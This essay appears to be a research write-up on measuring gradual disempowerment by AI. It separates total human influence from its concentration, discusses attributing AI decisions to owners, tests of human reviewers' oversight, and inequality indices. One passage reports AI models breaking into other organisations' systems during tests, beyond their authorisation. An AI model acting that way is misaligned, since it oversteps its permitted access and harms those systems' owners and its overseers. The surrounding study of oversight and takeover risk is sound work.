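### Does concentration make a later handover easier?

If a few people take control first, they might protect it better than a divided humanity could, or they might give it away with nobody left to object. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten organisations hold all the world's influence, and that over a decade each independently has a 10% chance of being willing to let AI run its affairs without effective human direction.

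The risk depends on how many of the ten organisations must be willing for a handover to start. If handing over gives one organisation such an advantage that the other nine must follow or collapse, one willing organisation is enough. If each organisation can block the change, all ten must be willing.

| What a handover requires | Chance with ten holders | Chance with one holder |
|---|---|---|
| One willing holder | 65% (1 − 0.9^10) | 10% |
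| Agreement of all holders | One in ten billion (0.1^10) | 10% |

Rival companies and countries are closer to the first row. Having fewer rivals should make a handover less likely, and Davidson expects concentrated power to make coordination easier. 80,000 Hours notes that a sole AI developer would face no competitive pressure to neglect safety. Officials within one government are closer to the second row. Each can refuse to cooperate, so replacing them with machines makes a handover more likely. AI could reduce the number of rivals and the number of people who can refuse at the same time, so a measure of spread should report the two separately.

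The calculation assumes that the ten organisations decide independently. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* attributes humanity's past resilience to having many parts that did not all fail in the same way. If all ten took advice from the same AI model, they might all make the same mistake, and having ten of them would offer little protection.

A sole ruler may also be less careful than assumed in the table. He might accept an arrangement that keeps him rich and powerful for a century and then leaves everything to his AI. The contest to become sole ruler is dangerous too, because higher stakes could make powerful actors more willing to gamble, as 80,000 Hours warns. A designer therefore cannot assume that a low spread either predicts a falling total or protects against one.

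### The case for tracking both

The two losses also have different causes. People lose influence to AI when systems don't do what people want, but influence can become concentrated because systems do what a few people want. A remedy for one loss may therefore do nothing about the other, or make it worse. The table gives the likely effects of some policies that Kulveit and colleagues or 80,000 Hours discuss, and of a merger like the one in the Apex story.

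| Policy | Likely effect on the total | Likely effect on the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Stop AI systems from owning assets | Protects it | None directly, as a few people may own everything |
| Merge rival AI projects into one | May raise it by ending a race | Lowers it |
| Give many people access to the best AI | Uncertain, since both misuse and defences may grow | Raises it |
| Audit AI models for hidden aims | Protects it | Protects it, unless the auditors gain too much power |

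A government that tracked only the total could merge its country's AI companies and see the indicator improve, while missing how much influence everyone outside the merged project had lost. It could also distribute AI widely and, if it tracked only the spread, miss a race that left nobody in control.

Tracking both the total and the spread takes more resources and makes comparisons harder. If one country does better on the total and another on the spread, readers cannot tell from the figures alone which is in the better position, and combining the two measures in a formula requires deciding how much weight to give each.

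A designer who can track only one indicator should choose it based on how reliable she expects AI to be. If AI will do what its owners want, the total probably won't fall much, so most of the change will be in the spread. If AI won't do what they want, she needs to track the total. The best reason to track both is that nobody knows yet which will be true.

### Can the thesis still be wrong?

Tracking the spread as well as the total seems to make the gradual disempowerment thesis too easy to confirm. Its supporters could say they were right if humans lose control to AI, and also if humans keep control but some gain at others' expense. Companies ignored laws and governments ignored voters long before AI, so critics could reasonably complain that the thesis now describes ordinary politics and that no observation could refute it.

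The complaint has some mathematical basis. Suppose the total and the spread each have a 30% chance of falling over the next decade for reasons unrelated to AI, and that these chances are independent. Someone who predicts that at least one will fall then has a 51% chance of being right by luck (1 − 0.7^2). With ten such indicators, the chance is 97%.

The solution is to make separate predictions in advance and tie each of them to the use of AI.

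| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Handover to AI | As organisations delegate more to AI, even their leaders lose the ability to change what they do | Leaders of highly automated organisations can still order a change of course and get it as reliably as before |
| Power concentration through AI | Where AI replaces more human work, ordinary people's wishes affect outcomes less, relative to those of people at the top | Workers and citizens in highly automated places keep as much influence as those in similar places with little automation |
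| Permanence | People who lose influence cannot get it back | They regain it against the wishes of those who hold it |

Another useful comparison is between the periods before and after organisations adopted AI. If influence was becoming concentrated just as fast before, AI is probably not the cause. Andersen and Ross used both kinds of comparison to study oil.

The evidence on concentration will still come largely from politics, including elections, lobbying and wages. That is acceptable because the claim being tested is that AI changes these things. The designer can test that claim without deciding how equal a society ought to be.

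### Concentration without catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki object that concentration alone does not establish either catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts either must explain how the concentration would become harmful and why the available means of correction would fail. The objection is correct, so a designer should not present a fall in the spread as proof that disaster is coming.

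But they say much the same about delegating decisions to AI, because people may keep the right to overrule or replace the systems they rely on. The objection is therefore no reason to prefer the total, but it is a reason to record how easily people could reverse a loss. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much influence people have now from the probability that they will avoid losing it for good. Power could be equally concentrated in two countries today even if only one country's citizens can remove their government at the next election.

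Permanence is hard to observe, because a failure to recover by a given date does not show that recovery is impossible. A designer can still look at what a reversal would require. For example, if a ministry has contracted out its tax assessments to an AI company, she could find out who has the authority to cancel the contract, how much notice they must give, and whether the ministry still employs anyone who knows how to assess a tax return.

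## Defining a person's influence when AI acts for them

If a ministry hires an AI company to make tax assessments and can still cancel the contract, it has some control over those assessments. To include that control in an index, a designer must define influence and decide whose influence each assessment represents. Either choice can affect whether the same change appears as a loss or a gain of influence.

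### A share of control or an ability to reach goals

Influence can mean a share of control over outcomes, so one party's gain is another's loss. It can also mean the ability to reach one's own goals, which can grow for everyone at once. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales makes a similar distinction between power-over, roughly the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not, and power-to, the capacity to do a wide range of things. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to because she becomes rich, her patients gain it because they get well, and nobody has to lose any.

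Suppose a town's 100 residents each direct an equal share of its spending, which totals $1 million a year. Then AI businesses arrive, and spending grows to $10 million a year while prices stay the same. AI systems that no human effectively directs control $8 million of it, and the residents control equal shares of the rest.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spending that residents direct | $1 million | $2 million |
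| Residents' share of all spending | 100% | 20% |
| One resident's share | 1% | 0.2% |
| What one resident can spend | $10,000 | $20,000 |

A resident who needs a $15,000 operation can now afford it, which she couldn't before, so her ability has grown even though her share has fallen by four-fifths. Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment. In Bales's terms, the residents are largely disenfranchised, because they no longer shape where their town is going, but not incapacitated, because they can still build good lives. Disenfranchisement in his sense is a fall in total human influence, since he would count even a dictator's whims as human influence over civilisation.

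The resident's ability still depends on her share whenever she wants something that others want too. If the town had once auctioned a meadow by the river, the residents could have pooled their money to save it from developers, since nobody else had any. Now the AI systems can outbid all 100 residents together by four to one. Her ability to get the laws she wants also depends on her share, because everyone has to live under the same laws, rich or not.

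A designer who measures ability also needs to know what people want and whether they know how to get it. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, for instance, base a formula on the goals each person can attain. But *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short forum post, points out that a remote control for the whole universe would give you little power if nobody told you what the buttons did. A commenter makes a similar point about music. A programmer who writes sound waves directly can produce any sound, but a piano is more useful to most composers. Bales also mentions that AI could shape what people want. If people came to want only what AI systems offered, they would score very well on ability.

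Shares are hard to calculate for a different reason, which is that different kinds of influence have no obvious common unit. As Bales notes, anyone who says that gains and losses of power sum to zero needs such a unit to add them. Dollars work for the town's spending, but there is no obvious way to convert a court ruling into dollars. A designer can avoid part of the problem by calculating shares separately for each kind of decision. She could also define influence by how often a person's vote is decisive, which suits elections and committees better than markets.

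She needs the share to detect a handover to AI, because the town's residents would appear to have gained if she measured only their ability. Reporting ability alongside the share would distinguish these residents from people who have lost influence and can no longer afford food.

### A million decisions and two rules

Defining influence as a share still leaves open who holds the share that an AI system exercises. Suppose 1,000 loan officers each use their own judgement to decide 1,000 applications a year, one owner's AI systems decide another million, and every decision counts equally.

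| | Credit the owner | Credit the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human share of all decisions | 100% | 50% |
| Owner's part of what humans hold | 50% | 0% |
| Each loan officer's part of what humans hold | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Conclusion | No handover, strong concentration | Large handover, no concentration among those who decide |

The two columns describe the same market, and the gap between them widens if the fleet grows to nine million decisions a year. Crediting the owner with the fleet's decisions keeps the human total at 100% and gives her 90% of it. Crediting the AI instead cuts the human total to 10%, which the loan officers still share equally, so the figures leave out the owner, who is the most powerful person in the market.

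We cannot decide by ownership alone whether an AI's actions count as a person's influence or the AI's. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, well outside what the models were authorised to do. Crediting the AI with everything is no better, since few people would say that a calculator decides how much tax somebody owes.

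### When a machine's decision counts as a human's

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define when a machine's action still belongs to a person. They write mainly about weapons that select their own targets, which critics fear will leave nobody responsible for wrongful deaths. They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because that person might just push a button whenever a light comes on. They say meaningful control requires at least two further conditions, tracking and tracing.

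Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and facts. If either had been different, its behavior would have changed to match. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave correct answers, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

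The loan fleet could fail in the same way. Suppose the owner wants to lend to people who will repay, but the fleet favours three districts where most people have steady jobs. It will seem to do what the owner wants until a factory closes and it keeps lending to the laid-off workers. A good record is therefore weak evidence of control, and an auditor has to change the instructions or the circumstances and check whether the decisions still match what the owner wants.

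Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. This can fail even if everyone involved is competent and well-meaning, because no one person may have both kinds of understanding. For example, the fleet's engineers might know its limits but think the owner is responsible for lending decisions, while the owner accepts that responsibility but overestimates what the fleet can do.

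Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone can control a system from a distance in space and time if the people and institutions around it are good enough. So how much AI spends without supervision, one of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose, does not by itself show a handover.

The two conditions leave a large gap for an index, however, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately do not say whose reasons the system must track, as long as they are human. A self-driving car may be under meaningful control because it follows traffic rules made by a public authority, even if its driver would interpret them differently. They also say that a weapon is under meaningful control when a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack. By that standard, the president whose AI police close the polling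 stations has meaningful control of those police.

This is enough to decide whether a decision belongs in the human total, but to measure spread, an auditor must also identify whose influence the decision reflects. To do so, she can look for cases in which people's wishes conflict. She might give the fleet an application that qualifies under the owner's policy but not under the regulator's rules. If the fleet refuses it, she should credit the regulator with at least part of the influence.

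The conditions were also meant for judging responsibility, which a person can have without influence. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin is responsible for the result but has no influence over how the coin lands. An owner who knowingly leaves lending to a system she cannot steer is in much the same position. She deserves the blame for bad loans, but a designer should credit her with influence only to the extent that the fleet's decisions track what she wants.

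### Testing whether the owner has control

Figures on how much people use AI are weak evidence of how much influence they keep. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of a world where everyone uses AI to write all of their code. The programmers might still decide what their software does, and many would be glad of the help. The post suggests supplementing usage figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job.

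Adoption figures can also overstate how much AI does. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system, where software drafted a reply to every patient message. The professionals used only 19.4% of the drafts, so counting drafts would exaggerate AI's role in answering patients.

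*Who's in Charge?* analyses 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude for signs that the user could end up with a distorted view of reality, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though the rate was much higher on subjects such as relationships. This measure is closer to influence than a count of users is, but it concerns people's control over their own lives. It would not capture a bank handing its lending to AI, because that could happen without anyone having a harmful conversation.

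For a system like the loan fleet, an auditor can test the owner's control directly.

| Can the owner ... | A possible test | Why a pass could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| predict the fleet? | She forecasts its decisions on 200 new applications | People can predict things they cannot change |
| correct it? | She changes one lending rule, and the auditor counts how many later decisions follow it | The fleet may follow small changes but not large ones |
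| stop it? | Staff switch it off for a day and decide the applications themselves | The bank may survive a day without it but not a month |

The prediction test comes from the forum post, which compares an artist who can realise a particular vision with someone who prompts an image generator and picks the best result. The person prompting has many options but often cannot predict what the generator will produce. However, a person can fail this test without losing control. If the fleet judges credit better than its owner, she should expect to be wrong about some individual applicants. She does need to predict the fleet's overall lending results, such as how many borrowers will default.

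As with the ministry's tax assessments, an owner who turns off the fleet needs people who can take over its work. If she has dismissed her loan officers, she would have to stop lending. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux also warns that AI would be costly and complex to remove once many institutions had built it into their decisions.

### Is the reviewer really deciding?

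Many organisations have a person approve what AI proposes. If that person approves everything as a matter of routine, crediting them with the decisions would hide the fact that AI is now making them. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI has authority over.

The override rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. If an AI system errs in 1% of cases, a careful reviewer who catches every error overrides it 1% of the time. If a system errs in 10% of cases, a careless reviewer who catches one error in ten also overrides it 1% of the time. A falling rate could therefore mean that the AI has improved or that reviewers have become less careful.

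*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes sending reviewers cases they ought to flag and seeing whether they do. Because the auditor knows how many errors she planted, she can tell which reviewers are careful. She should include correct cases too, since a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get full marks. She also needs a fair number of errors, because a reviewer who catches 8 out of 20 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

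Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers each use an AI coding agent for six tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, the programmers rated their confidence in their work at four or five out of five. The forum post lists people's own reports as one possible sign of disempowerment, but these programmers would have reported no problem.

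Skill and time made more difference. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. Participants spent 10.8 minutes per task when they found the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the real drop could be much smaller.

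Doctors miss errors as well. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics, all but one physician sent at least one faulty reply. epocrates reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, and that 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

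An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how much a suggestion can affect an expert's judgement. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms, probably often enough to make an attentive radiologist suspicious. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. If we judged influence by who signed each rating, we would still credit the radiologists with all of them.

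Giving reviewers more information may not help much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that showed a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. An organisation that measured only its reviewers' speed and confidence would have judged the display a success.

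These experiments put people in artificial situations, and planted errors may be harder to spot than real ones. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) counted errors that arose on their own while a human and several AI agents ran laboratory experiments. The human detected between 12% and 26% of the errors that one group of agents made. But the agents also caught many errors, often from code and logs, while the human tended to notice results that made no scientific sense. The agents caught some of the human's mistakes too, such as supplying the wrong data folder. A low catch rate can therefore mean that other members of the team caught the errors first.

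A trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers more reassuring evidence from practice. Researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who did not. They take this as strong evidence that doctors were not simply adopting what the chatbot wrote. However, copying would also be hard to detect if the chatbot mostly wrote what the doctors would have written anyway.

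Another weakness of planted errors is that they only test for failures that somebody has thought of and can easily imitate, as a commenter on the forum post points out. A reviewer may also spot a real error and say nothing because she fears legal liability, or her organisation may take months to act on it. An auditor should therefore track each reported error until the decision changes. Even then, a reviewer can only judge the options she is shown, and Boudreaux warns of AI that determines which options people see without ever making the final choice.

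### Turning test results into a share

Suppose a benefits officer reviews 1,000 AI decisions. If she worked through each case herself, she would disagree with 100 of them, but she catches only 39, the same rate as the programmers. After her review, 939 decisions match what she would have wanted, but 900 of them would have matched without it. So 39%, the share she corrected of the 100 decisions she would disagree with, is a better estimate of her influence as a reviewer than 93.9%.

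The remaining 61% may still belong to a person rather than the AI. If the system faithfully applies a minister's policy, that share should be credited to the minister, and influence within the office has become more concentrated but has not passed to the AI. If the system's decisions follow nobody's wishes, people no longer hold that influence. To find out which is the case, the auditor has to repeat the correction test with the minister.

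The same reasoning gives a middle column for the loan market. Suppose tests suggest that 600,000 of the fleet's million decisions follow the owner's wishes and the other 400,000 follow nobody's. Humans then hold 1.6 million of 2 million decisions, or 80%, and the owner holds 37.5% of the human part. These figures depend on the accuracy of the tests, so the designer should publish the results of the two simple rules next to them. If she later changes how she attributes decisions, readers can then see that the figures changed because of the new rule, not because of a change in the market.

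## Calculating the total and the spread as separate figures

In the loan market, the human total is 80%, and the owner holds 37.5% of that human part. The owner's share is only a rough indication of the spread because it leaves out how the 1,000 loan officers compare with each other. To cover everyone, a designer has to list each person's share and calculate both the total and the spread from that list.

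### From individual shares to two figures

She starts by choosing a population of n people and a kind of decision, such as lending. Using her attribution rule, she gives each person i a share s_i of all control over those decisions. AI holds whatever no human effectively directs. She then takes three steps:

1. Add up everyone's shares. The sum, H, is total human influence, and AI holds 1 − H.
2. Divide each share by H. The result, p_i = s_i / H, is person i's share of what humans hold, and these shares add up to 100% however much AI controls.
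3. Calculate the spread from the p_i.

Imagine a country of 100 people in four situations, all with invented numbers:

- **Baseline.** Humans hold 90% of control and share it equally, so each person has 0.90%.
- **Concentration.** Humans hold 95%. Five leaders have 18% each, and the other 95 people share 5%, which gives them about 0.053% each.
- **Even handover.** Humans hold 45% and share it equally, so each person has 0.45%.
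- **Near-total handover.** Humans hold 1% and share it equally, so each person has 0.01%.

### Measures of the spread

The simplest measure is the top share, the fraction of human influence that the k most powerful people hold. After concentration, the top five hold 90/95, or 94.7%. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) points out that the choice of k is arbitrary and can change the conclusion. With k = 1, the top share in the same country is only 18.9%, which sounds much less alarming.

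The median person's share is what the person in the middle holds when everyone lines up from least to most powerful. It is based on s_i, the share of all control, so it falls whether that person loses control to AI or to other humans. Concentration cuts it from 0.90% to about 0.05%, and the even handover halves it. But an analyst can't tell from the median alone whether control has gone to AI or to a few humans, since it would also be 0.05% if humans held 5% of control and shared it equally. The median can also miss changes far from the middle. It would stay the same if the 49 least powerful people lost everything to the five leaders.

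The Gini coefficient compares each person's share with everyone else's. It is the sum of |p_i − p_j| over all ordered pairs, divided by 2n. It is 0 when everyone has the same share and (n − 1)/n, or 0.99 for 100 people, when one person has everything. After concentration, shares differ only between leaders and ordinary people. There are 950 such pairs, counting each in both directions, and the gap in each is about 0.189, so the Gini coefficient is 950 × 0.189 / 200, or about 0.90.

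People sometimes confuse the Gini coefficient with the top share. *A Sociophysics Approach to Measuring Democracy in the Decision Making* (2026) applies the Gini coefficient to how often members of a group take part in consultations. It notes that "20% of members account for 80% of consultations" describes concentration but is not a Gini coefficient.

The Herfindahl index (also called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI) is the sum of the squared shares, p_1² + p_2² + … + p_n². It equals the chance that two randomly drawn units of human influence belong to the same person. Economists developed it for market shares, and *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) applies it to shares of voting power. After concentration, each of the five leaders contributes 0.189², or about 0.036, and the other 95 people add almost nothing, so the index is about 0.18.

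Few readers will know whether 0.18 is high. Antitrust authorities multiply the index by 10,000, which turns 0.18 into 1,800. *SoK* (Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to measure decentralisation in cryptocurrencies, cites older US thresholds that class 1,800 as "moderately concentrated". That label might be reasonable for a market with five or six competing firms, but it is a strange one for a country where 95 of 100 people have almost no say.

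The inverse, 1/HHI, is easier to interpret because it gives the effective number of holders, which is the number of equally powerful people who would produce the same index. Political scientists count parties the same way, so a tiny party barely adds to the count. For the country after concentration, the effective number of holders is about 5.6.

| | Baseline | Concentration | Even handover | Near-total handover |
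|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total human influence (H) | 90% | 95% | 45% | 1% |
| Median person's share of all control | 0.90% | 0.053% | 0.45% | 0.01% |
| Top five's share of human influence | 5% | 94.7% | 5% | 5% |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Herfindahl index | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Effective number of holders | 100 | 5.6 | 100 | 100 |

Concentration raises the total by five points while the median person loses 94% of her influence. In the last column, humans have lost almost all their influence, but the last three rows are the same as at baseline. A government that published only the Gini coefficient could report perfect equality even if people had almost no influence left.

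The Herfindahl index also makes it easy to tell if someone has skipped step 2. If a designer squares the s_i instead of the p_i, she gets 494 effective holders after the even handover and a million after the near-total one, both impossible in a country of 100 people.

### When the measures disagree

In the loan market, the owner has 600 times as much influence as any loan officer. The Gini coefficient is still only 0.37, a normal value for income in many countries, because 1,000 of the 1,001 people have equal influence. The effective number of holders is 7.1, which shows the imbalance much more clearly. But one person holds far more influence than each of the others, so the 7.1 does not mean that about seven people have similar influence.

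Real data show similar conflicts. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used over 13,000 public documents to record which organisations supply, fund or work with each other in AI. They calculated each organisation's share of the recorded relationships between companies, and they think shares of revenue would look more concentrated. For relationships that involve data, the Gini coefficient is 0.764 and the effective number of holders is 38. For investment, the figures are 0.780 and 83. So investment is slightly less equal by the Gini coefficient but has more than twice as many effective holders. It also includes more organisations (2,020, compared with 559 for data), and Cen and colleagues advise comparing the effective number with the actual number.

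They also found that the Gini coefficient, the share held by the top 10% and the effective number of holders all rose, roughly speaking, between December 2022 and June 2026. They conclude that concentration is increasing. The first two measures support this, but a rise in the effective number of holders is evidence of falling concentration.

Newcomers can produce this pattern. Suppose ten firms each have 10% of a market, and then 90 small firms enter and take 10% of the market between them. The Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.80, because there are now many pairs of firms with unequal shares. The effective number of holders also rises, from 10 to 12.3, because the ten large firms have lost some of their market share.

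When the holders are people, a designer can avoid this conflict by counting everyone from the start, including those with no influence. If the 90 newcomers had been in the data all along with shares of zero, the Gini coefficient would have fallen from 0.90 to 0.80, which agrees with the other measure. Ovezik and colleagues show that three people with 3, 2 and 1 units have a Gini coefficient of 0.22, and that adding a fourth person with nothing raises it to 0.42. The effective number of holders is 2.6 in both cases.

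Counting everyone also answers part of an objection raised by Ju, Valavi and colleagues in *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025). They argue that the Gini coefficient is a poor measure of decentralisation because it is 0 whether there is one holder, two equal holders or four. The coefficient is 0 in these cases only if the data leave out people who hold nothing. In a population of 100 with one holder, it is 0.99.

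Ju and colleagues prefer Shannon entropy, a measure of how hard it is to guess who holds a randomly chosen unit of influence. Like the Herfindahl index, entropy can be converted into a number of equal holders, but it gives small holders more weight. If one person has 51% of human influence and a million others share the rest equally, the entropy version gives about 1,700 holders and the Herfindahl version gives 3.8. *Statistical Confidence in Mining Power Estimates for PoW Blockchains* (2024) shows that when one party holds more than half, entropy can take almost any value, but the Herfindahl index must be above 0.25. A Herfindahl figure of four or more holders therefore rules out a single majority holder, which makes that version safer for anyone worried about domination.

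### Separating countries from the people in them

With the Theil index, we can measure inequality between countries separately from inequality within them, which we need to do if one democracy outgrows the rest of the world. The index is the sum of p_i × ln(n × p_i), where ln is the natural logarithm and n × p_i is what a person holds divided by what she would hold under equality. A person with no influence adds zero. The index is 0 if everyone is equal and ln(n), which is 4.61 for 100 people, if one person has everything. After concentration, it is 2.63.

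The number itself means little to most people. Its advantage is that it splits exactly into two parts. If country g has n_g people and a share P_g of all human influence, then:

- the part between countries is the sum of P_g × ln(P_g / (n_g / n));
- the part within countries is the sum of P_g × T_g, where T_g is the Theil index calculated for country g alone.

Suppose the 100 people live in two countries, A and B, with 50 people each, and all five leaders live in A. Country A then holds 97.2% of human influence. Inequality between the countries accounts for 0.57 of the index, or 22%, and inequality within A accounts for the other 78%. If A's citizens shared their 97.2% equally, inequality between the countries would still contribute 0.57, but inequality within them would contribute zero.

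These cases call for different responses. A treaty that gave B access to A's best AI systems might help in the second case, but in the first it would leave most of the inequality in place. The Gini coefficient is 0.90 in the first case and 0.47 in the second, but it does not generally split into inequality within countries and inequality between them when the ranges of influence in different countries overlap.

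The Theil index weights each country by its influence, which is a drawback here. If a dictator took all the influence in B, 49 people would lose everything they had, but the part within countries would rise by only 0.11 and the world figure would barely change, because B holds just 2.8% of the total. A designer should therefore also publish T_g for each country. A related formula, Theil's L, weights countries by population instead, but it is undefined if anyone has a share of zero.

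### Reading the two series over time

Suppose the country of 100 people goes through concentration and then a handover. By year 5, the five leaders hold 90% of all control. They then come to rely on AI systems they can no longer direct, and by year 10 they have no more influence than anyone else.

| | Start | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total human influence | 90% | 95% | 5.3% |
| Effective number of holders | 100 | 5.6 | 100 |
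| Five leaders' share of all control | 4.5% | 90% | 0.3% |
| Other 95 people's share of all control | 85.5% | 5% | 5% |
| AI's share of all control | 10% | 5% | 94.7% |

On its own, the effective number of holders would show a collapse and then a full recovery, even though the 95 ordinary people got nothing back. It recovered only because the leaders fell to their level. The total on its own would show a small improvement and then a disaster, with no warning in year 5 that a handful of people were making every important decision.

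On the four-way grid, the country first moves towards a higher total and a lower spread, then towards a lower total and a higher spread. The last three rows of the table show who gained and who lost. By year 5, the leaders had gained 85.5 points, while other people had lost 80.5 and AI had lost 5. By year 10, AI had gained almost exactly what the leaders lost. These are net changes, so they don't prove that influence passed directly from one group to the other, but an analyst can use them to decide where to look.

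A useful habit is to check, whenever the spread improves, whether the less powerful half of the population holds a larger share of all control than before. If it doesn't, the improvement came from losses at the top. The median share gives a quick version of this check, and here it stays at 0.053% from year 5 to year 10. (Sen and Atkinson adjustments go further and fold the spread into the total, at the price of hiding which of them changed.)

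Smoothed data can also make a trend look better supported than it is. If a statistician publishes a 12-month average every month, each figure shares 11 months of data with the one before. One bad month then pulls down 12 published figures in a row, which can look like a year-long slump. Ovezik and colleagues recommend using non-overlapping periods for any statistical test, because overlapping periods add data points but not much information.

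### What errors do to each figure

An auditor who overestimates everyone's influence by a tenth will overestimate the total by a tenth. The spread will be correct, because the error cancels out when she divides by H.

Random errors do the opposite. Suppose everyone has 0.90%, as at baseline, but the auditor's tests overstate the figure by 50% for half the people and understate it by 50% for the other half. The total is still 90%, but the Gini coefficient is 0.25 instead of 0, and the effective number of holders is 80 instead of 100. Testing more people does not remove this error, because random errors make an equal population of any size look unequal. The auditor can reduce it by testing the same people several times and averaging the results.

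Errors that mostly affect the measured influence of powerful people are more dangerous. They are also likely, because powerful people have more reason and more means to hide what they control. Suppose the auditor finds only half of what the five leaders hold after concentration. The effect on her figures depends on whom she credits with the other half.

| | True figures | Hidden half credited to AI | Hidden half credited to ordinary people |
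|---|---|---|---|
| Total human influence | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Median person's share of all control | 0.053% | 0.053% | 0.53% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Effective number of holders | 5.6 | 6.2 | 20.9 |

If a leader secretly instructs an AI system that seems to act on its own, the auditor will report a large transfer of influence from people to AI that never took place. If he acts through employees or relatives who seem to decide for themselves, the auditor will get the total right but miss most of the concentration. A designer who suspects hidden influence could calculate the figures with and without it and publish the results as a range.

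### Hidden power

People can also hide influence without lying, because it may pass through several layers of ownership. In *The network of global corporate control* (2011), Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston used 2007 data to trace these layers for 43,060 transnational corporations. They assumed that a majority shareholder controls the whole of a firm and any firms that firm controls. They found that 737 shareholders, or 0.61% of the total, held 80% of the control over these corporations' revenue. Revenue itself was less concentrated, with 4.35% of the actors accounting for 80% of it. The most powerful shareholders had about ten times as much control as their wealth would suggest.

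The result held up under two other rules for turning ownership into control, but it still measures what shareholders could do rather than what they did. Vitali and colleagues acknowledge a dispute over whether financial institutions, which made up three-quarters of the network's tightly connected core, actually use their stakes to control firms. The ability to control firms may be enough for a designer who follows Pettit and cares about what the powerful could do unopposed.

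Measuring the spread within each organisation separately can make influence look more widely spread than it is. Glattfelder and Battiston's *Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (2009) compares 48 countries and finds that control over the market as a whole tended to be more concentrated where individual firms had more dispersed shareholders. This can happen when the same few investors own part of almost every firm. Similarly, suppose a government has ten equally important ministries, each run by ten equally powerful officials, so that each ministry has 10 effective holders. The government as a whole has 100 if the officials are all different people, but only 10 if the same officials run every ministry. The designer should therefore add up each person's influence across organisations before calculating the spread.

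She also has to find out who is acting on whose behalf. Many holders of Bitcoin use several addresses, and Ovezik and colleagues found that grouping addresses by owner noticeably raised the Herfindahl index from 2016 onwards. Suppose one of the five leaders in the country of 100 people turns out to direct the other four. The effective number of holders drops from 5.6 to 1.1, which fits a country with a single ruler. The Gini coefficient only rises from 0.90 to 0.94, so it is a poor choice for detecting a power struggle among people already at the top.

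### Who belongs to the population

The figures for the same country can also differ greatly depending on whom the index covers. If it covers only the people who make major decisions about AI, it includes just the five leaders and the Gini coefficient is 0. If it covers everyone in the country plus 900 foreigners who are affected by the country's decisions but have no say in them, the Gini coefficient rises from 0.90 to 0.99 and the median share falls to zero, while the total and the effective number of holders stay the same.

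Limiting a measure to the largest holders can even reverse its trend. Ovezik and colleagues calculated the Gini coefficient of Bitcoin ownership over time, once for the 1,000 richest holders and once for all holders. The rank correlation between the two series was −0.93, so when one was high the other was nearly always low. An index covering only the 1,000 most powerful people could likewise improve while everyone else's position got worse.

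Leaving out inactive people causes a similar problem. A Bitcoin miner who is unlucky for a week disappears from that week's data, even though she was competing. A voter who acts once every four years would be missing from most monthly data on political influence. The designer of a measure can avoid this by taking the population from a census and measuring over a period long enough for people to use their influence.

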